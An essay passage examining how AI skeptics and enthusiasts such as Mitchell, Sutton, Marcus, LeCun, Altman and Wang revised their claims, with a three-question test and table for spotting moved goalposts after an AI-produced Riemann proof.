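Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former student of Hofstadter's, never took as firm a position as Marcus or Bender. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that people keep expecting human-level AI too soon because they repeat the same mistakes. For example, she wrote, they treat success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, and they describe programs with words like "understand", which overstate what the programs do.

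By 2026, Melanie Mitchell was focusing on how to measure what AI models do. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and wants to study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) writes that he and Mitchell now have mixed feelings about an AI test they both used to like.

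One of her cautionary tales is about Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been relying on the questioner's small movements to know when to stop.

A language model can likewise get a test question right for the wrong reason. It might have seen the answer before, or picked up a pattern in how people write such questions. It can't have seen the answer to an open problem in mathematics, since nobody knew it. Alpöge could still have nudged Claude towards a good idea without meaning to, though this is less likely for results that came from a single prompt.

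Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gave optimists one of their favourite arguments, but in September 2025, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he criticised language models for learning to imitate what people say instead of learning from what happens when they act. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

Sutton's view follows from what he wrote in 2019, though it looks like a reversal. He ended that essay by calling for agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and text is mostly a record of those discoveries. His criticism applies less well to models trained on rewards, which learn from the results of their own attempts. But he also wants a system to keep learning while people use it, and in most products the weights stay fixed.

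### A test for moved goalposts

People are entitled to refine a claim when they learn more. Three questions help to tell this from moving the goalposts:

1. Did the person publish the new standard before a machine met the old one?
2. If an earlier prediction failed, does the person say so?
3. Does the new claim come with a result that would count against it?

The table applies them to both sides, using the later statements described here. The last two rows are about Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

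| Person and later claim | New standard came first? | Admits a failed prediction? | Could a result refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter: AI may soon surpass people | No new standard | Yes | Not by any fixed date |
| Griffiths and colleagues: networks undermine the case for symbols | Yes | Partly | Yes, with better tests |
| Chomsky: models explain nothing about human language | Yes, by May 2022 | No | Partly |
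| Marcus: success in mathematics won't carry over | Yes, in 2024 | On valuations, not on mathematics | Yes |
| LeCun: text alone won't give human-level intelligence | Yes, by June 2022 | No | Hardly |
| Bender: models have no meaning | Yes, in 2020 | No | No |
| Mitchell: we measure machine cognition badly | Yes, in 2021 | No dated prediction | Partly |
| Sutton: learning from experience will win | Yes, in 2019 | No failed prediction | Yes, but with no date |
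| Altman: "AGI" isn't a very useful term | No | No | No |
| Wang: superintelligence is arriving | No | No earlier prediction | Not by any fixed date |

Most of the doubters do well on the first question, partly because it's easy for people who write a lot. Marcus has published hundreds of posts, so he can usually find an old one that fits the latest result.

Some leading doubters did not acknowledge problems with their earlier claims. Marcus had called a forecast of major mathematical results "pure fantasy", and his post on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't mention that remark. LeCun replaced his table example with ones about cars and robots, without saying that the table example had been a mistake. Hofstadter is the clearest case of a doubter who did acknowledge such problems.

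On the third question, LeCun's claim is nearly impossible to refute, because the most capable systems won't have learned from text alone. The leading commercial models already learn from images as well, and any car that drives itself everywhere will almost certainly have learned from cameras. Marcus's claim is easier to test. He will have been wrong if models start to do as well in fields where no program can check the answer as they do in fields where one can.

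The Riemann proof also made it tempting to redefine success. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. The article's introduction calls this a "radical new definition", but the wish for understandable proofs is old and reasonable. Mathematicians had the same argument about the four-colour theorem in 1976, when a computer checked more cases than anyone could follow. It is harder to defend the claim that a computer-checked proof is no proof at all if people can't understand it, since the problem was to find out whether the hypothesis is true.

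Enthusiasts have changed their standards too. In Fortune, Marcus recalls that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was still promoting scaling in a talk in May 2024. The largest gains after that came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which many enthusiasts now also count as scaling. For OpenAI this is a fair refinement, because the GPT-3 team said in 2020 that pure prediction would probably hit limits and suggested reinforcement learning. It is not a fair refinement for people who had promised that a bigger GPT-4 would be enough.

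Altman's case is worse because he questioned the usefulness of the term "AGI" only after using it to set expectations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. That August he said AGI was "not a super useful term". He may be right, since researchers define it in many ways.

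Wang made his claim two days after the Riemann proof appeared. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, describes superintelligence as AI with intellect beyond human capability. The proof is some evidence that such a system is getting closer, but it needed an expert's guidance and covers one field. LeCun's retort about driving doesn't refute Wang, because Wang said that superintelligence was on its way, and an AI that can't drive today might learn to later.
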